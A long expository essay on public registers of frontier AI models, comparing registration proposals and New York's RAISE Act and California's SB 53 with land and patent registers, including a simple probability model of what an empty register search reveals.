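# Public registers of frontier AI models and restricted capabilities

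## What a public register of AI models is and what it is asked to do

A register is an official list that an authority keeps up to date. It records persons or things that have a particular legal status or that someone has reported to the authority. Governments keep registers of companies, land, medicines, pesticides and nuclear materials. Proposals for national registers of the most capable AI models followed in 2023, and several governments now require the developers of such models to register, or to file or publish information. New York opened a sign-up portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). An entry is what a register records about one person or thing, and much of the argument about AI registers is about what an entry should contain and who should be able to read it.

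### The thing on the list

The models at issue are neural networks, large mathematical functions that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the numbers inside the network, which are called weights or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 family ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

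Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a stand-in for capability because developers can measure it fairly easily and more compute generally yields a more capable model. New York and California define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. But *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight to nine months. If these estimates hold, the compute needed falls by a factor of six to eight over two years, so a model just under the threshold in 2026 may be more capable than one well over it in 2024.

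Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It costs little compared with the original training but can change the model's behaviour a great deal. Fine-tuning turned models that only continued a text, such as the original GPT-3, into conversational ones such as ChatGPT, and researchers have also used it to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to give it similar abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. A derivative model is one made from another model by fine-tuning, distilling or compressing it, or by merging it with a third.

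A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It can greatly improve a model's performance without changing the weights. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which was then tested on theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe). The average score rose by 0.275 across 72 runs, and the best harness raised the score from 0.489 to 0.912. A register entry that describes only the weights would not reflect this improvement.

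### Developers, models, systems and restricted items

The word "registry" causes some confusion because it also has a meaning unrelated to government. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI regulation in 2024, notes that engineers also use "model registry" for a private database in which a developer tracks its own training runs.

Official registers differ in what they list. New York's lists companies that develop AI. A register of models has an entry for each model or family of closely related models. Others list deployed systems, meaning particular uses of AI by particular organisations. Canada's federal register, which the government published in November 2025, does this. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) counts 409 systems in it, from more than 40 institutions. The EU's database of high-risk systems is also organised by use, while China collects filings on algorithms that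 can influence public opinion. Registers of restricted items cover things that only some people may hold or use. For example, the US Federal Select Agent Program keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins and a database of the organisations that handle them. An AI counterpart would have to list restricted capabilities, such as advanced cyberattack, and the groups that a developer or government allows to use them.

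What a register lists determines what a search can find. A hospital that buys an AI triage service might find the vendor's supplier in a register of developers but still not learn which model the service uses. In a register of deployed systems, it might find the service but learn nothing about the underlying model, which could also be used in hundreds of other products.

### Registering, licensing and publishing

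Registration obliges someone to report, whereas a licence is permission that an authority can refuse. McKernon and colleagues write that a licensing scheme determines who may engage in an activity in the first place. Licensing also requires far more infrastructure than registration. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* lists a dedicated agency and clear eligibility criteria or standards for testing models before sale, and estimates that these would take months, if not years, to set up.

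Publishing a report on a company's own website is different from registering with an authority. New York's law requires large developers to register with the state and, separately, to post a safety framework and a transparency report on their own websites. A collection of company web pages is not a register, because no authority keeps it complete or current and readers need to know a company's name to find its page. These pages can still be useful. California's frontier AI law relies on company disclosure combined with government checks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as a way to produce evidence about risks before anyone settles on firmer rules.

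*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as four tools, each with its own problems. In practice, registration can work much like licensing if the law forbids anyone to use an unregistered model and the authority can remove models from the register, even if no one has to pass a safety test to register.

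### When the listing makes the right

Property lawyers distinguish between constitutive and declaratory registers. Listing in a constitutive register creates the legal status, so anything unlisted lacks it. A declaratory register records a status that exists whether or not the thing is listed.

Land registers can be constitutive or declaratory. Croatia's is constitutive. *Legal effects of Registration*, from ELRA, the association of European land registries, explains that a buyer there who has signed the contract becomes the owner only once the register records the right. Lithuania's is declaratory, and ELRA classes registration there as voluntary, so a buyer can own a house that the register does not yet show as theirs. In Scotland, the old Register of Sasines is declaratory and the newer Land Register is constitutive.

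Someone who finds no entry in a constitutive register can generally conclude that no right exists, but a missing entry in a declaratory register may mean only that no one registered the right. Even constitutive registers leave some rights out. ELRA notes that under the Land Registration Act 2002, which governs England and Wales, unregistered "overriding interests" can still bind the registered owner.

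A compute threshold is declaratory. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model under New York's definition whether or not its developer reports it.

### The 2023 proposal

In July 2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), a commentary that did much to frame the debate. It began by arguing that governments knew little about these models. Only the companies knew what they were building and which safety tests they had run, and even they could only guess what their rivals were doing.

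They proposed a national register of large generative models, with the threshold set near or slightly above GPT-4's abilities. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run it. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the weights or the training data itself. Only the government would receive the descriptions, and it would have to keep them confidential to protect trade secrets. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, and a developer that filed deceptive or inadequate information would face at least removal from the register.

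In their Carnegie paper, Hadfield and colleagues compared this with the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a set of amendments to the draft law adopted in June 2023. The amendments covered foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, a provider would have had to register its model in an EU-wide database before making it available, and also meet duties on data quality, performance, cybersecurity and sustainability. Hadfield and colleagues objected that the database was public, which in their view exposed commercial details that deserved protection, and that registration was combined with substantive requirements they thought premature.

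Proponents argued that a register would help officials enforce existing laws, such as export controls and the ban on biological weapons, and that running it would build expertise inside government. They also argued that registration would separate scrupulous developers from evasive ones, because anyone who failed to meet such a light requirement would merit a closer look from law enforcement.

That last claim is weaker than it sounds, because a register lists only the developers who came forward. Hadfield and colleagues expect most if not all compliance to come from people who mean no harm. To identify the others, an official has to discover an unregistered model some other way and then rule out innocent explanations, such as a developer misjudging the threshold. The commentary does suggest that customers could ask a developer for evidence of registration. This puts pressure on a company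 that sells to businesses, but not on a group that trains a model for its own attacks and sells it to nobody. The commentary cites no existing register that has separated harmful developers from harmless ones, so the claim rests on reasoning alone. Guha and colleagues, including Cuéllar, name evasion as one of the main institutional problems of registration, alongside the volume of filings, and add that the criteria for registering may not track risk.

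### The 2024 proposal

McKernon and colleagues worked out the idea in detail the following year. Their work is not an independent second opinion, since Hadfield is a co-author and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, but they address questions that a short commentary could skip.

Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it. McKernon and colleagues considered earlier registration and rejected it for now, partly because developers train many models they never release and partly because nobody can yet report test results for a half-finished model. A model would qualify if it crossed any of several thresholds, for which they offer sample values: 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one), or 10^12 parameters active while it runs. A much lower threshold of 10^23 operations would apply to models that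 specialise in dangerous fields such as biology or cyberattack.

The entry would be far fuller than the one Carnegie sketched. It would cover the company's legal identity, the model's purpose, size, compute and data, and a rough description of its architecture and hardware. It would also cover whether anyone can download the weights, how the developer protects them, the results of the developer's own tests, and how the developer monitors the model for problems after release. Developers would confirm or correct the entry twice a year, but they would not need a licence or have to meet any safety standard.

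McKernon and colleagues see a register as mainly benefiting the government, which could use it to monitor the technology, identify the models a rule applies to, write new rules on better evidence and train its own experts. They would enforce registration chiefly through the market, by requiring business customers to verify that a model is registered before using it, with fines as a backup.

Customers need a way to verify registration, so McKernon and colleagues propose a public portal for checking whether a given developer has registered a given model. Only approved officials would see the register's contents. Some of the reasons for secrecy are about safety, since test results could show attackers what a model can be made to do, and the location of a data centre could help a saboteur. They also give tactical reasons, writing that a private register would be easier to enact because it would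 draw less public scrutiny and less resistance from AI companies.

### Officials and outsiders need different entries

A register that serves government insight should collect whatever helps officials judge risk, much of which a company would reasonably want to keep from competitors. A register that serves public certainty has to give notice, which means letting outsiders know that something is protected or controlled before they act. It can leave out most of the technical detail, but what it shows has to be open, current and easy to match to the model a person is dealing with. The fields that McKernon and colleagues propose divide roughly as follows.

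| Part of the entry | Use to an official | Use to an outsider | Public in their design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and model name | Knowing whom to contact or sue | Finding the right entry | Yes, through the portal |
| On the market or recalled | Following up a withdrawal | Knowing whether to stop using the model | No |
| Licence terms and openness of weights | Judging how far the model can spread | Knowing whether copying or altering it is allowed | No |
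| Compute, data and parameters | Estimating ability, applying thresholds | Working out whether the model had to be registered at all | No |
| Security measures and test results | Judging the danger of theft or misuse | Some, though publication could help attackers | No |

The fourth row creates a difficulty for the portal. If a company looks up a model and finds nothing, either the developer has broken the law or the model falls below every threshold and did not have to be registered. McKernon and colleagues would require customers to check a model only if it qualifies for registration, but the figures that determine this are in the closed part of the register. They expect developers to give large clients contractual guarantees about whether a model qualifies. Those clients would still be relying on the developer's word, though they would have a legal claim if it were false. Small users would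 have no such guarantee.

Sharing information between governments also does not help a member of the public who consults the register. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. This would tell regulators in other states a great deal but give the public no new information. Disclosure can also be layered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to the commitments that AI companies signed at the Seoul summit in 2024, which combine public transparency with further detail for trusted parties such as a developer's home government. Someone would still have to decide which facts to make public, and neither registration proposal addresses this in much detail beyond the fact of registration itself.

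Three questions therefore remain open. Can an outsider learn from a public register what is protected or controlled? How does registration change what developers and researchers do? Where does a register fail because what it lists can be copied, altered and recombined?

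## What a register can tell someone who looks something up

Before buying land, selling software or building on someone else's AI model, a careful person tries to find out whether another party's rights or a government's rules restrict it. A public register helps them only if it gives notice, and having the right document on file is often not enough to do that. Property scholars have studied why for decades, first for land and ordinary goods and later for patents.

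### Standard forms and the cost of checking

Two people can write almost anything into a contract, but courts recognise only a few kinds of property rights. Lawyers call this limit the *numerus clausus* ("the number is closed"). For land in common-law countries, the main kinds are outright ownership, ownership that ends if a stated condition fails, ownership for life, and the lease. *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (Merrill and Smith, 2000) explains the limit by the effort it takes strangers to find out which rights exist.

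They imagine a hundred people who each own a watch. One of them, A, sells B the right to use A's watch on Mondays. The law treats this as only a contract between A and B. If courts treated it as a property right instead, buyers would pay A less for a watch they couldn't use on Mondays, so A would bear that part of the cost. But once word of the sale got around, anyone buying one of the other ninety-nine watches would have to check whether someone else held a Monday right to it. A would pay nothing towards those checks. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

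In the English case *Keppell v. Bailey* (1834), the buyers of an ironworks had promised, for themselves and all later owners, to take their limestone from one quarry and ship it on one railway. The court held that the promise bound the people who made it but not later owners. Lord Chancellor Brougham worried that if such promises bound later owners, people could hardly know what rights and duties came with any piece of land.

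A short list of legal forms also prevents some people from getting the arrangement they want. Each form the law adds reduces this problem by less than the one before and gives everyone more to check, so the best number of forms is where the two effects balance. A register makes checking easier, which raises that number. Merrill and Smith point to secured loans, where the law relaxed strict limits on the types of security once lenders could give notice by filing.

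Richard Epstein, another American property scholar, argued that people should be free to create any restriction on land they like, provided they record it. Merrill and Smith answer that a recorded right still takes work to understand, and that even land records can require long searches in which people make mistakes. An owner who invents an unusual restriction gets a lower price for that parcel, but doesn't bear the extra work it creates for people checking other parcels. How much extra work it creates is an empirical question that the watch example can't answer. Merrill has since written, in *Property as Modularity*, that Smith's later work improved on their simple account of standardisation.

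The same thing happens with AI licences. An engineer who understands the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source text, knows the terms of every model released under it. But Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama models, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Once a few developers write their own licences, users have to read the terms of every model in case they contain a similar clause. If a register stored each licence as free text, users would still have to do all that reading, but a short menu of standard statuses would spare them some of it.

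### Why a land search usually works

James Bessen and Michael Meurer's book *Patent Failure* (2008) centres on notice. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, they observe that people rarely put up an expensive building on someone else's land by mistake. Investors look for boundary markers, read the deeds and order a survey before they build. If they find a conflict, they buy the rights they need or change the plans.

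Bessen's 2009 presentation to the US Federal Trade Commission, *Patent Notice and Markets for Technology*, gives four conditions for notice: public boundaries, predictable boundaries, possession, and low-cost clearance (the work of securing permission in advance). Land does well on all four. Anyone can inspect the records, two surveyors will usually place a boundary in about the same spot, an owner's presence on the land is often visible, and a search costs little compared with a building.

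Land also stays in place and cannot be copied, so a search starts from a known location and leads to a small number of entries. A buyer rarely has to wonder whether an entry describes the parcel they are looking at.

Title insurance is some evidence that this works in practice. It pays out if a buyer's ownership of land turns out to be defective. In a talk described in Tushnet's notes in *Works in progress* (2006), Meurer contrasted patents with title insurance, whose existence suggests a mature and predictable market.

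Some land registers protect people who search them even though they don't list every right. Merrill and Smith describe Japan, where a buyer can acquire a property right without registering it but cannot enforce it against third parties until it is registered. The register is therefore an incomplete list of owners, but a stranger who finds no entry is still fairly safe because the law puts the risk of a missing entry on the owner who failed to register.

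Inventions, designs and texts have no location, so a register has to hold a representation of them. *The Making of Modern Intellectual Property Law* (Sherman and Bently, 1999) traces how British law came to rely on such representations in the nineteenth century. Applicants supplied drawings, samples or written descriptions, and officials and courts increasingly worked from these instead of the intangible creation behind them. A drawing in a file is stable, and a clerk can number it and compare it with others. But while a surveyor can match a plot of land to its entry by going to the spot, someone has to judge whether a particular object is the one shown in a drawing.

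### Software patents are public but hard to use

A patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from doing. Patent offices publish them, and anyone can search them. Even so, *What's Wrong with the Patent System?* (2007) presents evidence that software patents have more severe boundary problems and lead to higher litigation costs than most other patents. It attributes this to abstraction. Matching words to a technology is difficult in any field, but especially so when the technology is itself abstract and courts have relaxed the rules that limit abstraction elsewhere.

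One example in Bessen's slides is US patent 4,744,028, on Narendra Karmarkar's method for linear programming, the mathematics of dividing limited resources among competing uses. In 1986 mathematicians showed that his method was formally equivalent to a version of an older technique, the barrier method. An engineer using a barrier method could read the whole patent and still not know whether it covered their program.

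Lemley (2012) objects that many owners of software patents claim what a program does instead of what they built. A rival who writes entirely different code to get the same result may then infringe, and comparing the two programs line by line will not reveal the infringement. A register of restricted AI capabilities would have the same difficulty, because an entry such as "advanced cyberattack" also describes what a model does. Two companies' models could have different weights and both fall under that entry, and a user would have to test them to find out.

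Bessen (2012), in *Limits of Property*, reports that the chance of a patent ending up in a lawsuit was 1.1% for chemical patents, 4.6% for software patents and 13.7% for business methods, a subset of software. Appeals over the meaning of a claim were 2.2 times as frequent for software patents as for patents overall, and 6.7 times as frequent for business methods. These figures are now old. Lawsuits are an imperfect measure of unclear boundaries, because owners also sue more when more money is at stake. The appeals are a more direct measure, but if owners of software patents sue more often, that alone will account for some of the extra appeals.

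Applicants also have reasons to be vague. Menell and Meurer (2013), in *Notice Failure and Notice Externalities*, argue that inventors and creators can sometimes gain by obscuring the scope of their rights or keeping others unaware of them. Kevin Collins, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, lists the costs to everyone else of finding the owners and boundaries, working out how far the rights extend, and resolving disputes. The person who claims the right pays for none of this. Menell (2012) calls this a second market failure. Intellectual property exists to fix the first, which is that rivals can copy an invention for much less than it cost to develop. An AI developer that fills in its own register entry is in a similar position to a patent applicant, because a broad description reveals less to competitors and leaves the extra work to the register's users.

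Publication can also come late. According to Tushnet's notes, some patent claims stayed hidden for long periods or changed during the application without being published. Economists have measured how earlier publication affects other inventors. It solves part of this problem, but it does not make a vague claim easier to understand. Tushnet also writes that most businesses do not even try to work out what published patents cover.

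The US Supreme Court tried to make patent claims clearer in *Nautilus v. Biosig Instruments*. Varadarajan's *Of Fences and Definite Patent Boundaries* describes how the decision raised the standard of definiteness and overturned a test that many ambiguous claims had survived. The higher standard affects the wording of an entry, but a searcher still has to compare that wording with a product.

### Is land really so clear?

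Mossoff (2013), in *The Trespass Fallacy in Patent Law*, objects to comparing patents with land altogether. He finds that Bessen and Meurer support their claim that people rarely build on a neighbour's land with a single endnote, which reports four California lawsuits in three years over improvements made in good faith. He writes that nobody had formally studied how often trespass disputes arise. Court records would also miss the many disputes that neighbours settle by letter or take to a zoning board. In his view, the critics compared carefully collected data on patents with an idealised picture of land.

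Mossoff also thinks they compare the wrong things. A fence marks where a parcel ends, but a landowner owns an estate, which is limited in time and permitted use as well as in space. In an Illinois dispute that began in the 1970s, a family had granted land to a school district for school purposes only. The court had to decide, largely from the position of the word "only", whether the district's ownership would end automatically when it stopped using the land for a school. The court could not have settled this with a survey. Mossoff finds such arguments very similar to fights over the wording of patent claims.

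I think he is right about the endnote: four lawsuits in one state cannot support a general claim about land.

But the objection does not make software patents any clearer, and Mossoff accepts that unclear law is a legitimate reason for reform. It also doesn't undermine Bessen's figures on software and chemistry, because they compare patents with other patents. All of these patents are in the same public records, so publication alone cannot explain why patents in some fields are litigated so much more often.

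Studies Mossoff cites found that the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, reversed or changed lower courts' readings of claims in 33% to 44% of cases. Mossoff is also right to be careful with this popular statistic. He points out that it fits a general theory of litigation by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, in which parties settle the easy disputes and fight over the close ones, so results approach 50-50. High reversal rates are therefore weak evidence about the average patent.

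His point about estates matters for the design of an AI register. A hospital or a software company that looks up a model needs the entry to identify it exactly, and also to state which uses the developer or the law permits, who may use it in those ways and until when.

### What an empty search is worth

People often search a register hoping to find nothing. How much an empty result should reassure them depends on three quantities. The first is *p*, the share of looked-up items that are controlled. The second is the coverage, *c*, the share of controlled items that the register lists. The third is the matching rate, *m*, the chance that someone who has a listed item recognises it from its entry. We assume for now that nobody matches an item to the wrong entry.

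A search finds a controlled thing only if the register lists it and the searcher recognises it, which happens with probability *cm*. The search misses it with probability 1 − *cm*. Controlled things that produce an empty search therefore make up a share *p*(1 − *cm*) of everything people look up. Uncontrolled things always produce an empty search, and they make up 1 − *p*. The chance that a thing is controlled although the search found nothing is the first share divided by the sum of both:

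*p*(1 − *cm*) / [*p*(1 − *cm*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 200 are controlled (*p* = 0.2). The register lists 180 of the 200 (*c* = 0.9), and searchers recognise half of those (*m* = 0.5), so they find 90 controlled models and miss 110. Searches for the 800 uncontrolled models also find nothing, so 110 of the 910 empty searches, or 12.1%, concern a controlled model. The table repeats the calculation for other values. All of these values are illustrative and are not estimates of any real register's quality.

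| Coverage (*c*) | Matching rate (*m*) | Chance that the thing is controlled after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 12.1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 11.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% |

The chance was 20% before any search. If half of all matches fail, even a complete register lowers it only to 11.1%. In the case shown in the second row, an authority that found every missing model would lower the chance by one percentage point, while perfect matching would lower it by almost ten.

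A constitutive register is complete by definition, but a searcher can still fail to recognise that the thing they are looking up is listed. Patents come close to this case, because an invention has no patent until the office grants one, and the office publishes what it grants. Apart from pending applications, coverage is nearly perfect, and the trouble with software patents is almost entirely that searchers fail to recognise the relevant ones. A declaratory register, such as a list of models above a compute threshold, can also omit things that belong on it.

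The result also depends on how common controlled things are. With *c* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.5, the chance that something is controlled despite an empty search is about 0.6% if one thing in a hundred is controlled, and about 35% if half are. An empty search is therefore much more reassuring for an ordinary spam filter than for a powerful model from an unknown source. The average coverage may also overstate the coverage of such models, since a developer who hides a model's origin probably did not register it.

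Searchers could also match a model to the wrong entry. If 5% of uncontrolled models resembled some entry closely enough to mislead a searcher, only about 69% of apparent hits in the 12.1% example would be real. In the remaining cases, people would give up on, or pay for, something they were free to use.

Lawmakers can protect searchers from the risk of a missing entry without improving the search, as Japan does for land. For example, they could refuse to enforce an unregistered licence restriction against someone who searched in good faith. They seem less likely to do the same for a model that can help attack a power grid, because the harm would fall on people outside the deal. The Japanese rule also does not help someone who overlooks an existing entry.

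### What the law protects in a model

"Controlled" in the formula can mean that a government restricts a model or that a private party has rights in it. Private rights come from at least four areas of law, which protect different parts of a model. The details below follow US law.

| Protection | What it can cover | Does it depend on registration? | What an outsider can look up |
|---|---|---|---|
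| Trade secret | Secret weights, training data and methods | No | Nothing |
| Copyright | Code; possibly weights | No, though owners of US works must apply before suing | Entries for works that someone chose to register |
| Patent | Designs and methods of training or running a model | Yes, the office must grant it | The full text of the patent |
| Licence terms | Whatever the parties agree | No | The developer's own page, if it is still attached to the model |

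A register could record that a company claims a trade secret in a model, but publishing the weights to show what the claim covers would destroy the secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This suits a company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access to the model's answers. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this protection for them, though its training data may remain secret. The Act also lets rivals discover a secret independently or by reverse engineering. Whether distillation counts as reverse engineering is debatable, and developers commonly forbid it in their terms of service.

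Copyright begins when an author records a work in some lasting form. It clearly covers the code that people write to train and run a model, but whether it covers the weights is less clear. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a computer-generated picture. An optimisation algorithm, rather than a person, sets the individual weights. Developers can reply that people chose the data, the architecture and the training settings, and that the weights express those choices. However, weights are also functional, and copyright does not protect a method of operation.

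The Copyright Office's catalogue is of little help here. Registration is voluntary, so a missing entry shows only that the work wasn't registered. For software, the Office normally accepts the first and last 25 pages of source code and lets applicants black out trade secrets. Someone with an unlabelled copy of a registered program may therefore be unable to match it to its entry.

Of the four, only patents have an official register that defines what each right covers. Google, for example, holds a US patent on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. But such patents cover a design or a method, usually not a particular set of weights. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet cannot see how the developer trained it, so they cannot compare the training method with a patent claim, even if the claim is clear.

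Licence terms are what most users of downloadable models encounter, and their force depends partly on whether copyright covers the weights. Merrill and Smith, in *The Property/Contract Interface*, distinguish property rights, which hold against everyone, from contract rights, which hold between the parties. If copyright covers the weights, a person who copies them without a valid licence infringes, even if that person never agreed to anything. If it does not, the licence may be only a contract, which would bind whoever accepted it but perhaps not a stranger who received the file from them. People who upload modified models to public hubs also often leave the terms out.

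The registration proposals of 2023 and 2024 would do little about any of this, because both would keep the contents of the entries confidential. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, proposing to register AI systems and data as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or company. Machine-readable legal terms would be attached by cryptography and checked whenever the system acts. This would address the problem of missing terms, but only where the software checks for them. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and these could include someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on a private computer.

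## What the current laws put on the public record

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires any company that trains frontier models and takes in more than $500 million a year to register before operating one in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's frontier AI law closely but adds a register of developers, which California does not have.

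### New York lists companies

The duty to register, in section 1428, falls on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement with an office of the Department of Financial Services. The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. The statement has to give:

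- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its main place of business and of its offices in New York;
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone who holds 5% or more or did so in the past five years, and for a publicly traded company only those who hold 50% or more;
- three people who will answer questions from the state.

All of this concerns the company, and the Act does not require the statement to name any models. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. Releasing a new model does not require early renewal, so a statement filed in January 2027 could stay current until January 2029 even if the company replaces every model it sells.

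A company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year's penalty is $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. The company also owes its share of DIGIT's running costs, which large developers split. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, misleads the public about its risks, or breaks its own safety framework. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* treats the two kinds of penalty as distinct, but the Act's wording leaves room for the attorney general to argue that an unfiled statement is a document the company failed to transmit.

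It is unclear how strictly the state will enforce the registration requirement. According to The Paypers, a spokesperson declined to tell reporters how the state would act against companies that do not register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act a week after the portal opened, and said that hiring for it was under way.

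The Act does not require filers to pass a safety test, so a place on the list shows only that a company filed its paperwork, not whether its models are safe.

### What the public will see of the filings

Section 1428 requires DIGIT to maintain and publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. The published list must omit the contact details of the three named people. The New York State Senate text excludes only those details, so DIGIT could presumably also publish the addresses and owners, but the Act requires only the list of developers.

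The rest may be available through a public-records request. The Act exempts safety incident reports and assessments of the risk of internal use from New York's public-records law, but it has no such exemption for disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore ask DIGIT for a company's ownership pages, although the law's general exceptions, such as those for trade secrets and personal privacy, might still block the request.

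The portal opened on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to use it, so any list published before then would be incomplete. The Act sets no date for publishing the first list, and it is unclear whether DIGIT has published any names yet. A National Law Review guide written after 17 November covers the portal, the deadline and the penalties but doesn't mention a public list. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), from a small news site, notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any covered company or product. Infobae and The Paypers both list OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, which is a safe guess given their size but not an official finding.

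### A company that is not on the list

A developer's absence from New York's list does not tell a buyer, such as a hospital, whether the developer has trained a frontier model. The developer may have trained one but earned less than $500 million, in which case it must publish information and report incidents but does not have to register. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 can lawfully stay off the list until 2028.

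A developer may have other lawful reasons not to file. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. Its definition of a "person" includes nongovernmental organisations, so it appears to exclude government laboratories. The last possibility is that the developer was required to file but is late or never intended to. The hospital cannot tell this case from the others, because it does not know the developer's training compute and, if the company is private, probably does not know its revenue.

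A hospital that finds a developer's name on the list learns that the company has trained, or started to train, at least one frontier model. It still does not know whether the model it is buying is one. A large developer typically sells several models of different sizes, some of which may be well under the threshold, and the list has a single entry for the developer.

Under the previous section's formula, New York may achieve high coverage of companies. Few firms have both half a billion dollars in revenue and a model of this size, and an official could probably find most of them by reading the business press. But because the entries are companies, the matching rate for models is zero unless the searcher already knows who made the model, and even then the search leads only to the company's name.

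The proposals of 2023 and 2024 relied on business customers to check a register before using a model. New York's Act does not require customers to do this. Its penalty clause probably does not cover a customer who runs a frontier model on its own machines, because only large frontier developers have a duty to file. The wording leaves some doubt, since the clause refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act does not define.

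DIGIT could turn its list into a register of models without a new law. Section 1428 lets the office decide what information the statement must contain, and section 1429 lets it consider further publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. DIGIT could ask each company to name the frontier models it has on the market, then publish the names. This should not give trade secrets to rivals, the usual objection to detailed public entries, because a company that sells a model has already made its name public. DIGIT could leave out unreleased models, whose names and existence may be confidential.

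### Reports on developers' own websites

Most of what New York and California law makes public about individual models appears on the developers' own websites. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has applied since January 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and, according to The Paypers, adds independent audits.

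In its framework, a large developer has to explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. New York defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The developer has to review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reason for it, within thirty days.

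The transparency report is about one model. A frontier developer of any size must publish it before or at the moment it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. (The question of which modifications count belongs to a later section.) The New York State Senate text requires the report to contain:

- the developer's website and a way for a member of the public to contact it;
- the model's release date, the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces;
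- its intended uses;
- any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large developer adds summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

The restrictions on use come closest to notice as described in the previous section. A hospital that reads them before buying should learn of any general ban on, say, using the model for diagnosis. But developers must disclose only "generally applicable" restrictions, so they need not mention a condition they impose on one group of customers or a version they offer only to approved users.

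The required items do not include training compute, the number of parameters, the sources of the training data or any identifier that would distinguish one version of the model from another. The model's name is not required either, though a report would almost certainly include it.

The lack of a compute figure matters because training compute determines whether the law applies. Both states let a developer publish the required information in a system card or model card, the documents that AI companies have long issued with their releases. Companies also issue these cards for models below the threshold, and neither law requires a developer to label a card as a filing. A reader who finds a card therefore can't conclude that the model is legally a frontier model. If the card doesn't discuss catastrophic risk, the reader can't tell whether the developer broke the law or had no duty to discuss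 it.

California publishes no list of the companies its law covers, so readers have to find the right websites themselves. They could use New York's list as a partial index. Both states use the same compute and revenue thresholds, so nearly every company on New York's list should also have the framework and reports that California requires. The list would still omit smaller frontier developers, which have to publish transparency reports in both states.

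Readers also have to trust the companies' own account. New York forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state can enforce this rule, so a customer who relied on a misleading report would need some other legal ground to sue, such as fraud or breach of contract.

### What developers may black out

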